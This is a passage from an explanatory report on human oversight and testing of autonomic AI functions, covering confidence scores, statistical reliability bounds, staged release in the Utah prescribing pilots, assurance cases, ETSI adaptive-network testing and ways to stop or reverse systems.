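Even well-calibrated confidence scores may not improve decisions. About half the students in the vehicle experiment also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Tatasciore and colleagues told them that these words meant 90 and 60 per cent, and made sure the program was right exactly that often. These students did no better overall than the others. When the program was highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of its correct advice, compared with 87 per cent when it was somewhat confident, but they rejected only 64 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 74 per cent. Relying more on advice that is usually right is sensible, but it makes the remaining errors harder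 to catch.

One reason for such results is that people and AI often find the same cases difficult. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which users were more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations, but made no better decisions because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

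In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a different answer from the AI, even after the analysis controlled for who was right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers adjusted an AI's calibrated probabilities for the way people misjudge probabilities. A designer who makes this adjustment has to decide whether it is acceptable to show overseers a figure other than the best estimate.

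Using the score to decide which cases need a human check may work better. Tombach and colleagues tested a rule that sent every scan with a score below 60 per cent to a radiologist, whatever the tool's result. The rule added 73 scans to review and reduced missed bleeds from about 20 to 16. It did not catch the remaining 16 because the tool had given those scans scores of at least 60 per cent. The threshold was chosen using the same scans, so other hospitals would have to test it again.

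Confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A model that can output only "bleeding" or "no bleeding" divides its confidence between those two answers, even if the scan is unlike anything in its training data. Such a scan can get a high score if it happens to resemble one category in the features the model measures. Calibrating the model on familiar scans does not prevent this. Abraham and colleagues describe the same problem in drones, where a vision model trained only in good visibility can give wrong answers with high confidence in poor visibility.

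This is why the proposed drones compare the scene with the training images instead of relying on the score alone. A hospital could likewise compare a scan's slice thickness, scanner model and image quality with those in the tool's tests. If they differed too much, the display should show "outside tested conditions" instead of a percentage. Such checks miss any difference that nobody thought to measure.

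### Designing the screen with overseers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports what overseers asked for. In four workshops, 12 computer science students and psychology researchers, all with grading experience, oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check the grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

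Each group then designed an interface on paper. Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully, and interact with other people and with the AI. Their designs included confidence scores, highlighted passages and filters for borderline cases. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

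Two of the groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. They felt that having to decide on every test would draw them back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

The researchers then compared these ideas with SMART, a model from work psychology. It holds that good work is stimulating, lets people master their tasks, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They listed 12 points for designers to consider and warned about some of the participants' wishes. A friendly, human-like AI may make the work less lonely but also make overseers less critical. Feedback can support mastery, but a count of all the unchecked tests could overwhelm people or lead them to go back to grading everything. Freedom to correct each grade increases autonomy but makes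 the overseer's role less clear, so some participants preferred to give up that freedom.

The workshops didn't test whether any of these interfaces would help people find more errors, and grading is less urgent than emergency medicine or network control. Leaving out the "accept" button also means the log can't show whether the overseer checked a grade or never looked at it. One participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least confident about, which is a reasonable use of limited time but leaves the AI's confident mistakes until last.

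McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts in each role before writing the requirements. Their guide also includes a questionnaire in which users rate a system's observability, predictability and other qualities as high, medium or low, and describe what is missing. Their answers can reveal gaps in a display but can't show that it helps people catch errors. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display increased students' trust and usability ratings, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

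## How much confidence in an autonomic function does the evidence justify?

Trust is a person's attitude to a system, whereas confidence is how strongly the evidence supports believing the system is reliable. One can change without the other. The fuller display in the vehicle experiment raised students' trust without making the program more accurate, and two years without problems can do the same for an engineer's trust in the network controller. A company deciding whether the controller may act alone needs to know how much of that trust the evidence supports.

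### Initial and continuous trust

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, uses the word "trust" for both. Its *Concepts and principles of trust for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2024), a non-binding specification from a focus group, defines trust in a network as a measurable degree of confidence in letting it govern itself with little or no human intervention. It separates a subjective part, which depends on whoever authorises the network, from an objective part, which depends on the network itself. The focus group worried about both too much trust and too little. If telecoms companies can't tell reliable products from risky ones, they may keep to familiar technology, and the reliable products then never get the live experience they need to improve.

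Initial trust starts with an evaluation in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the live network. The focus group recommends expressing the result as a percentage. The company weighs this figure with subjective factors and chooses one of six verdicts. "Fully trust" allows the network to run itself in all situations until the next evaluation, "highly trust" allows it in some situations, and "tend to trust" in only a few. Under the three grades of distrust, the company returns the product to its provider for improvements or a complete rebuild. Continuous trust then requires the company to repeat the evaluation during operation and adjust the permission. ITU's *Autonomous networks* (2023), the formal Recommendation Y.3060, keeps the distinction between initial and continuous trust.

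An advantage of this process is that every permission expires. But the focus group didn't specify which percentage earns which verdict, so one company could "fully trust" a network at 92 per cent and another could reject it. ITU's *Trustworthiness evaluation for IMT-2020 and beyond with autonomous network functions* (2025) has since added metrics and ways to calculate them. Even a well-defined percentage is incomplete without the number of tests. If a controller handles 92 of 100 test cases correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. If it handles 9,200 of 10,000 correctly, the equivalent figure is about 8.5 per cent.

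### What a test without failures shows

If the controller gets all 100 test reroutes right, its failure rate may still be above zero, because the engineers may have been lucky. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* assumes a constant probability p that the software fails on any one input, so the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p were 10 per cent, the controller would pass all 100 tests only about three times in 100,000 attempts, so the engineers can safely rule out a failure rate that high. They can't rule out a rate of 1 per cent, because the controller would then pass all the tests 37 per cent of the time.

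To find an upper bound, the engineers look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent |
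| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 500 | 0.6 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent |

A single failure in 100 trials would raise the bound from 3 to about 4.7 per cent.

The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce a perfect run less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is lower. To calculate that probability, people also have to state what they believed about the system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer this Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They show that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure.

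### One failure in a billion hours

A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But after n hours of testing without failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which falls to one in a billion per hour only after three billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one test system, or 342 years for 1,000 running in parallel.

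Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years if they test one copy and 114 years if they test 10,000. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose testers had removed six bugs, extrapolated to the reliability an aircraft would need, and estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the work slows down because faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

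Computers have since made long simulated tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but note that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software reproduces real conditions and judges the results correctly. They also reject a single numerical limit for every system. The evidence obtainable for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code differs from that obtainable for a national air traffic control network.

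Most autonomic functions have easier targets. If the company can accept one harmful reroute in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 reroutes without a harmful one, which would take three months at 10,000 a month. This figure applies only to the usual mix of reroutes. If only three of the 30,000 followed a double link failure, the upper bound on the rate of harmful reroutes after such failures is still 63 per cent. If no double failure occurred, the record gives no bound for that situation.

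### When the bound stops applying

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions represent real use and that the system doesn't change.

Repeated readings of the same situation aren't independent. If 30,000 reroutes came from 300 separate incidents, and the controller handled each incident either well or badly throughout, the engineers have 300 trials, and their upper bound is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. The same applies to a CT tool if a vendor counts every slice of a patient's scan as a separate test.

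Representative conditions are harder to establish. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it into a figure for another one. A hospital with different scanners therefore can't simply adopt the vendor's bound. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a report from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers of complex autonomous systems probably won't know how often each combination of inputs, internal states and tasks will arise, so they can't draw a representative sample. The report exempts simple functions such as anti-lock brakes, which respond when the reading from an easily understood sensor crosses a threshold.

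Any change to a system, even a repair, weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Engineers who find a fault in test 60, fix it and pass the next 40 tests therefore have 40 failure-free trials of the new version, rather than 99 successes in 100 trials.

If a function keeps adapting, there may never be enough evidence about any one version. Suppose the controller retrains its model every week and makes 2,500 reroutes between updates. The bound for each version can be no lower than 0.12 per cent, and even ten years without a failure would not improve it. Sparrow and colleagues add that it is difficult even to predict which states a system that learns in service might reach.

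Tests of the old version still provide some evidence after a small update, but engineers can't use the formula to work out how much. They need a separate reason to believe that the new version behaves like the old one. One solution is to keep part of the system fixed. If a separate check blocks every plan that would overload a link, and the engineers never change that check, its test record remains valid through updates to the model. That record supports a claim about overloads, but not about whether the model chooses good routes.

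### Releasing a system in stages

No single test provides all the evidence, so companies can give an autonomic function more authority in stages as the evidence grows. For the network controller, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | What the controller does | What good results still leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Reroutes traffic in a copy of the network | Faults that the copy doesn't include |
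| Shadow operation | Plans reroutes from live data but carries none of them out | How the real network would have responded |
| Recommendation | Proposes a reroute, which an engineer makes or replaces with another | Whether the engineer would have chosen it without the proposal |
| Action with approval | Makes the change after an engineer agrees | How it behaves at full speed |
| Action alone within limits | Handles single link failures without asking | Rare conditions and anything outside the limits |

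During shadow operation, the company can compare the controller's plans with the decisions of the engineers on duty, as long as the engineers can't see those plans. Once they see a recommendation, their agreement is weaker evidence because the recommendation may have influenced them.

Approval has a different weakness, which is that an engineer who approves 20 changes a day never sees how the controller behaves when it makes one every ten seconds. At full speed, it might move traffic south, find that link too busy, move the traffic back north and repeat. The company could look for this in a full-speed simulation, then let the controller act alone on a few unimportant links before extending it to others.

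A function should move to the next stage when it has produced the required evidence, however long that takes. It should move back when an update or a network change makes that evidence out of date.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is using staged release in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a regulator to set aside specific state rules while a company tests an AI product. Under one such agreement, an app from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October 2026. It scores a patient's acne from photographs, then uses the score and their medical history to choose from eight creams and gels.

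HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month.

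If the physicians find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 per cent after 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500, provided nobody changes the app in between. An error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be a poor basis for letting a CT tool decide who needs surgery.

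The conditions for moving to the next phase allow some errors. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law-firm note, reports that the app must agree with the physicians at least 95 per cent of the time. If it agreed on exactly 95 of the first 100 patients, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 per cent. The app must also miss no "hard stops", cases it has to pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* (2026) lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. If only ten patients in the first phase had a reason for a hard stop and the app caught all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26 per cent.

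These bounds also count only the errors that physicians recognise. If physicians recognise a share d of the wrong prescriptions, the bound becomes approximately:

upper bound on the true error rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If d is 50 per cent, the bounds double to 6 and 1.2 per cent. Seeded errors could give an estimate of d. But if physicians never recognise a type of error, for example because another skin condition looks exactly like acne in the photographs, their reviews provide no bound on its rate.

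Physicians also disagree with one another, so a disagreement with the app isn't always the app's mistake. An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, illustrates this. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed those the first didn't approve, and in 97 per cent of all cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical licensing board, states that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

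The 91 per cent figure is the better one for judging the system. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had not approved the AI's recommendation, so the extra review could only raise the score. A fair procedure would also send a second physician some of the cases the first had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

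Utah improved one of Doctronic's conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to move to the second phase. It now needs 250 in each group of medications, and each group advances separately. If 250 prescriptions contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2 per cent. Under the old rule, a group with only 25 of the 250 would have advanced with a bound of 11 per cent.

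Ordinary use doesn't test every danger, however many patients take part. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also mentions that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Even a perfect result on those cases would support an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the error rate only for similar patients who use the app honestly, and only if the company knew the right answer in each case.

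Nolla's last phase can detect a large decline in quality, but slowly. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician checks 100 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 3 per cent. The sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error, but by the time the physician checks it, about 30 patients may already have received a wrong prescription.

### Putting the evidence together

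An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It makes a claim, explains why it should be true and presents the evidence. A good one also includes counter-evidence. Sparrow and colleagues recommend this approach for autonomous systems because nobody can test them exhaustively. A hypothetical case for the network controller could contain the following.

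| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a single link failure, fewer than one reroute in 1,000 overloads another link |
| Argument | The tests cover the single failures that occur in service, and a separate check blocks any plan that exceeds a link's capacity |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent test reroutes without an overload, which give a bound of 0.1 per cent; four months of shadow operation |
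| Counter-evidence | A technician halved the south link's capacity without updating the record, and both the controller and the check used the old figure |

The counter-evidence weakens the argument because the controller and the check rely on the same record, so both can fail together. In response, the company could narrow the claim to links whose recorded capacity matches the router's own measurement, and improve the design by restricting the controller to those links.

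Engineers often make a similar mistake when they count a person as an additional safeguard and assume that the person's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose a CT tool and a radiologist each miss 10 of 100 bleeds. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same bleed only once in 100. But suppose 20 of the bleeds are faint, and each misses 9 of those and 1 of the 80 clear ones. Both will then miss the same bleed about four times in 100, even if their errors are independent within each group, so a hospital that multiplied the two overall miss rates would underestimate these shared misses by a factor of four. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in software, where separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

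A developer's good record also justifies less confidence than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successful projects and no failures, someone with no other information should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes and no failures, the next project therefore still has a one-in-12 chance of failing.

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. A developer who wants approval starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his official review in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that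 mattered.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that the bias is a reason to write and review them differently. They say writers should have to record what would defeat each step of the argument, and independent reviewers should try to defeat it. Defenders can also argue that an assurance case at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge, and that the usual alternative is weak. That alternative is to prescribe good engineering practices and check that developers followed them. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that such practices work, and no agreement on what following a major industrial safety standard proves about a system's reliability.

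This reply is convincing only if the reviewers have the time, access and authority to reject a safety case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised. A hospital buying a CT tool could ask an outside radiologist to look for failures by collecting difficult scans and running them through the tool before reading the vendor's argument that there are none.

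## How can a system that adapts itself be tested?

Engineers can learn from a test only if they can put the system into a chosen state, observe what it decided and why, and judge the result against a standard. These three abilities make up a system's testability. Payroll software usually allows all three, because the same hours and rates always give the same payslip and an accountant can work out the correct amount. All three are harder when a system learns or operates in a closed loop.

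### The three parts of testability

The network controller's state includes the load on each link, its recent readings, any unfinished changes and, if it learns, what its model has retained from past traffic. Two controllers with identical software can therefore respond differently to the same overload. Because the controller runs in a closed loop, it also starts to change the test state as soon as engineers create it. If they load the north link to 95 per cent and then prepare to cut the south link, the controller may move the traffic before they are ready.

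Observing the system is also difficult, especially when a learned model provides only a plan and a score. Even engineers who know what the controller did may not know whether it worked. If the load on a link falls after a reroute, the cause could be the reroute or a routine drop in traffic at lunchtime. ETSI's guide *Approaches for Testing Adaptive Networks* (EG 203 341, 2016) notes that different configurations can give users the same service, so a tester who measures only the service can't tell which one the network is using. Networks with many small local loops are the hardest to test, because the loops act fast and the tester may have no access to the information they use.

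Software testers call the standard for judging a result an oracle. For the CT tool, it can be a diagnosis that later scans confirm. For a reroute, there may be dozens of acceptable answers, and nobody may know the best one. ETSI's technical report TR 103 910, *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), points out that developers often use machine learning in surroundings too varied to specify completely, such as road traffic. Testers then have no full description of correct behaviour. Learned models also have an expected error rate, so one wrong output doesn't prove there is a fault. Hard limits are an exception, so if the controller must never overload a link, a single overload is a failure.

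### ETSI's guide to adaptive networks

ETSI uses "adaptive network" to mean one that changes its own configuration to meet targets that people have set. The guide describes a deployment stage, in which the network starts up and configures itself, and an initial optimisation stage, in which it adjusts to real or test traffic until it reaches a stable condition that ETSI calls "converged". Maintenance, new or removed equipment, a fault or a change of targets can disrupt this condition, and testers then look at how well the network returns to it.

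ETSI (2016) groups the functional targets by what they measure: whether users can connect, whether they stay connected, how long the network takes to become stable again, the quality of service, and how much equipment, computing and energy the network uses. Different targets apply at different stages. After a fault, for example, the guide covers all of these except quality. Leaving out quality is reasonable when a network has just lost a base station, but the network could pass the recovery test and then settle into a state with poor call quality. Engineers should therefore keep measuring once the network is stable, when the quality targets apply.

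Testers may need to know the network's targets, which adaptive functions it contains and, for each one, whether it is active, which settings it controls and how it influences the result they are measuring. Some of this information comes from the network and some from its supplier. Testers don't necessarily need to know the algorithms.

The guide has two types of test scenario. Type A1 imitates users' activity, such as calls, browsing and video. Many real or simulated phones create background traffic, while one or a few take measurements. Testers must be able to repeat the scenario, but if every call starts at exactly the same moment in each run, they will miss problems that depend on other timings. ETSI therefore recommends some randomness, which the testers should document.

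Type A2 covers events that users can't cause, such as a failed base station or a new energy policy. When a base station fails, its neighbours might tilt their antennas to cover the gap. If the station was only restarting, the network has to adapt again when the station returns, and a test that ends too early would miss this second adaptation. Engineers can combine the types by removing a base station under heavy traffic.

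A test case has the same basic steps in either type. Engineers establish the starting state, take baseline measurements, apply the scenario, wait for the network to adapt, measure again and give a verdict. In the simplest scheme, the network must meet every target to pass. If testers can't interpret a result, the whole test is inconclusive, unless the network has clearly failed another target. In a more elaborate scheme, some targets are mandatory and others are weighted. ETSI wants an unstable network to fail whatever its other scores, but doesn't specify the weights, so two companies could reach different verdicts on the same network.

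### Testing AI decision elements and learned models

The guide covers whole networks and reproduces only a short framework for testing single functions. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Test Systems, Testing AI Models* (2020), a white paper, expands this framework for GANA, ETSI's four-level architecture for autonomic networks. GANA calls its autonomic functions decision elements. A supplier has to state what its decision element will improve, and testers check that claim. The supplier can keep the algorithm secret.

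In an active test, testers feed the element chosen inputs, intercept its action and judge whether it would help. In a passive test, they watch the network's performance over time. Passive tests work even when nobody can intercept the actions, but their results are easy to misread. If a supplier claims that its element keeps link utilisation below 80 per cent, meeting that target in a month when most staff are on holiday proves very little, because traffic would probably be low anyway.

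An ETSI white paper distinguishes models that engineers retrain before release from models that keep learning in the live network, and says the latter need continuous testing. It also suggests that the test system may need to be intelligent, in which case engineers must establish confidence in that system too. Suppliers are responsible for validating their elements, building trust in them and having them certified before they join a test of the whole network. A network company may want an independent check, because a supplier has an interest in a favourable result.

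This framework is still a draft. ETSI's *End-to-End Autonomic Security Management and Control in Multi-Domain 5G Networks* (2026), published in July, still refers readers to the white paper for testing methods. It treats an AI decision element as a model that engineers must test before it goes live, and adds security tests to the functional and performance tests.

TR 103 910 covers machine learning in general and extends testing to the training data, the training settings and the software around the model. It recommends that testers weight failures by how often each situation occurs in service. Suppose the controller passes all 90 tests of ordinary situations and fails 5 of 10 tests of rare ones. Its raw failure rate is 5 per cent, but if the rare situations make up only 0.1 per cent of real reroutes, the expected rate in service is 0.05 per cent. Testers also have to consider severity, because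 those few failures could cut off emergency calls. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) likewise uses risk to decide which tests an AI system needs.

Engineers usually can't repair a learned model by correcting one line, and retraining it to fix one weakness can create another. They should therefore repeat every earlier test after each retraining. There is also no agreed way to show that a set of tests is complete. In ordinary software, testers can count the lines of code their tests run. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that tests activate in a neural network, but ETSI considers it unclear how anyone could show completeness this way.

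### What different methods can find

Engineers can test a network controller without knowing the best route if they specify what must never happen. For example, payroll traffic must stay on the north link, and no link may carry more than its measured capacity. A program can then search thousands of simulated situations for violations. This method finds only violations of written rules. The rules must also require action, because a controller that never moved any traffic would satisfy the payroll rule. For example, a rule could require every avoidable overload to end within five minutes.

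Testers can also change the input and check whether the output changes as expected, which is called metamorphic testing. If they swap the names of two identical links, the controller should swap them in its plan. If they mirror a head scan, the CT tool should still find the bleed, now on the other side. They have to choose carefully which changes to make and what results to expect. In ETSI's example, flipping a handwritten digit should not change the model's answer, but a mirrored 2 can look like a 5. A system can also pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. Comparing two implementations of the same model has a similar weakness, because both may contain the same error.

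Scenario tests can reveal faults that appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose engineers vary four conditions, such as traffic level and time of day, with three values each. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values from different conditions. They include only a third of the combinations of any three conditions, so they could easily miss a fault that depends on three conditions at once.

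In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose, for example by cutting a link, delaying the traffic counts or restarting the controller halfway through a change. They should also corrupt the controller's information. Cutting the south link shows how the controller handles a failure it can detect, while halving the link's capacity without updating the record shows whether anything detects that the record is wrong. The second test would have exposed the bad reroute described earlier, as well as any safety check that relied on the same record.

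Such tests are safest in a digital twin, where engineers can fail two links without disconnecting customers. But if the twin takes its capacities from the faulty record, the bad reroute will look successful. ETSI warns of a comparable problem in laboratories that send radio signals through cables instead of over the air. The cables remove interference between base stations, so the network may behave completely differently than it would in the field. Engineers can check a twin by comparing the results it predicts for routine changes with what happens in the live network.

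Replaying recorded traffic tests a new version of the controller on realistic inputs, including coincidences that nobody would have invented. It also lets engineers compare two versions under the same conditions. The recording becomes less reliable once the new version makes a different decision, because it contains people's and computers' reactions to the old version's decisions. Callers redial after a dropped call, for example, and many programs send data more slowly when a link is full. The CT tool doesn't have this problem, since its flags don't change the recorded scans.

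### Two loops that pass alone and fail together

A network can also fail even when each of its functions works as designed. ETSI warns that functions may interact during operation in ways nobody anticipated, so testing them one by one may not be enough. If engineers divide a network into smaller parts for testing, they must not split a control loop, because that would change the loop's behaviour.

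In this invented example, an energy saver and a load balancer both control the north and south links. If both links stay below 45 per cent of capacity for five minutes, the energy saver moves south's traffic to north and switches south off. It switches south back on if north exceeds 95 per cent. If a link stays above 80 per cent for one minute, the load balancer divides the traffic equally between the two, switching on any link that is off. Switching a link on takes another minute.

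Suppose total traffic is constant at 85 per cent of one link's capacity. With only the energy saver running, south switches off and north carries the full 85 per cent. With only the load balancer running, each link carries 42.5 per cent. Both results are stable, and both functions pass. When they run together, the following happens.

| Minute | Event | Load on north | Load on south |
|---|---|---|---|
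| 0 | Both links are on | 42.5 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| 5 | The energy saver switches south off | 85 per cent | Off |
| 7 | The load balancer has switched south on again | 42.5 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| 12 | The energy saver switches south off | 85 per cent | Off |

The cycle repeats every seven minutes, and calls may drop each time the traffic moves. An engineer who reviewed the two logs separately would find no wrong decision in either. The average loads, about 55 per cent on north and 30 per cent on south, also look healthy. ETSI recommends examining how individual measurements vary over time, because averages can hide this kind of instability.

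The following test would expose the oscillation.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Both links on, both loops active and their stored readings cleared; repeat with south off |
| Scenario | Constant total traffic at 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 110 per cent of one link's capacity, for an hour at each level |
| Measurements | Loads every ten seconds, without averaging; every dropped call and every time a link switches on or off |
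| Pass | After the first 15 minutes, no link switches on or off and no calls drop |
| Diagnosis | After a failure, restore the starting state and repeat the test with each loop frozen in turn |

The network fails at 85 per cent and passes at every other level. If the oscillation stops when either loop is frozen, the engineers know that the interaction causes it. The choice of traffic levels matters, because the loops conflict only when the total is high enough to overload one link but low enough for the energy saver to act:

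80 < total traffic < 2 × 45

If the engineers had used steps of ten percentage points, they would have tested 80 and 90 per cent and missed the problem. They would also have missed it if they had stopped each run after four minutes. A run should last several times as long as the slowest loop takes to act.

One possible repair, based on the formula, is to let the energy saver act only when both links are below 40 per cent, so that north can't exceed 80 per cent after the move. A threshold of 35 per cent leaves some room for fluctuations, but it keeps both links on at some traffic levels that one link could handle alone. Making the energy saver wait longer would only slow the oscillation.

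Real traffic can change while a network is still adapting. ETSI warns that this can make the network swing between different stable configurations, so engineers should also repeat the test with rising and falling traffic. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of functions. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and some problems may involve three or more functions. Engineers could start with functions that change the same setting, or functions that change something another one measures.

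### What engineers should build in

The test above requires controls that are difficult to add to a finished product. ETSI asks for three: switching adaptation on and off, saving the network's configuration and restoring it. For a system that learns, the saved state must also include the model and any stored history. Engineers should plan for the following features from the start:

- Adaptation needs separate switches for learning and acting. Engineers can then test a fixed model while it still controls traffic, or stop all changes and inspect the network.
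- Test interfaces should let engineers set a state, supply a false reading and intercept a plan before the system carries it out. ETSI's 2020 white paper proposes operations called Snapshot, Audit, Monitor and Explain for AI decision elements. Access needs strict protection, because an attacker could use the same interfaces to disrupt the network.
- Each model needs a version number, which the log should record with every decision. The company should also keep the training data and settings, so that it can rebuild an old version and investigate what changed.
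- Recorded inputs should match what the system received, including late, missing and contradictory readings. A cleaned recording may no longer contain the cause of a failure.
- Limit checks should be separate from the model and simple enough for engineers to verify without it.

The network controller's overload check, for example, should use the capacity the router measures. Engineers can test the check just below, at and just above the limit, and confirm that it blocks the plan if the capacity reading is missing or out of date. They also need to test what the controller does after a plan is blocked, since it might resubmit the same plan every ten seconds while the overload continues.

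This check would not have stopped the oscillation, because neither link exceeded its capacity. A second check could count how often a link switches on or off and freeze the energy saver after the third switch in half an hour, leaving the south link on. In the example, it would act at minute 12. Engineers could verify this check with a list of switching times, without a model.

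## How should stopping, overriding and reversing be built?

A separate check can freeze an autonomic function that breaks a written limit. But some faults stay within every limit, and the overseer has to intervene in those cases. Interventions differ in how much of the system they change.

| Intervention | What the overseer does | Network controller | CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves an output unused | Ignores a proposed reroute | Ignores a marked spot that is only a calcification |
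| Override | Replaces the system's decision with another | Keeps video calls on north although the controller chose south | Reports a bleed on an unflagged scan |
| Reverse | Undoes an action that has taken effect | Restores the earlier forwarding rules | Returns a wrongly promoted scan to its old place in the list |
| Pause | Suspends a function for a time | Blocks new reroutes for an hour while measurements continue | Suspends flags for scans from one new scanner |
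| Move to a safe state | Puts the system in a condition where it can stay without causing harm | Puts all traffic on fixed routes with spare capacity | Switches the tool off, so that scans return to their normal order |

Ignoring an output doesn't stop a controller that acts on its own. Reversing a change restores the earlier settings but doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. An engineer can bring back the old routes but not the calls that dropped, and correcting a report doesn't undo an operation based on it.

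These powers usually belong to different people. In the CT example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can change a single report, while a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions, and then informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor.

### An overseer who can act and an action that helps

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for a successful intervention: oversight capability and feasibility. Overseers are capable if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, understand the situation and can coordinate with anyone who shares the job. An intervention is feasible if it is available at that moment, addresses the actual risk and doesn't require too much effort or money or create too much new danger.

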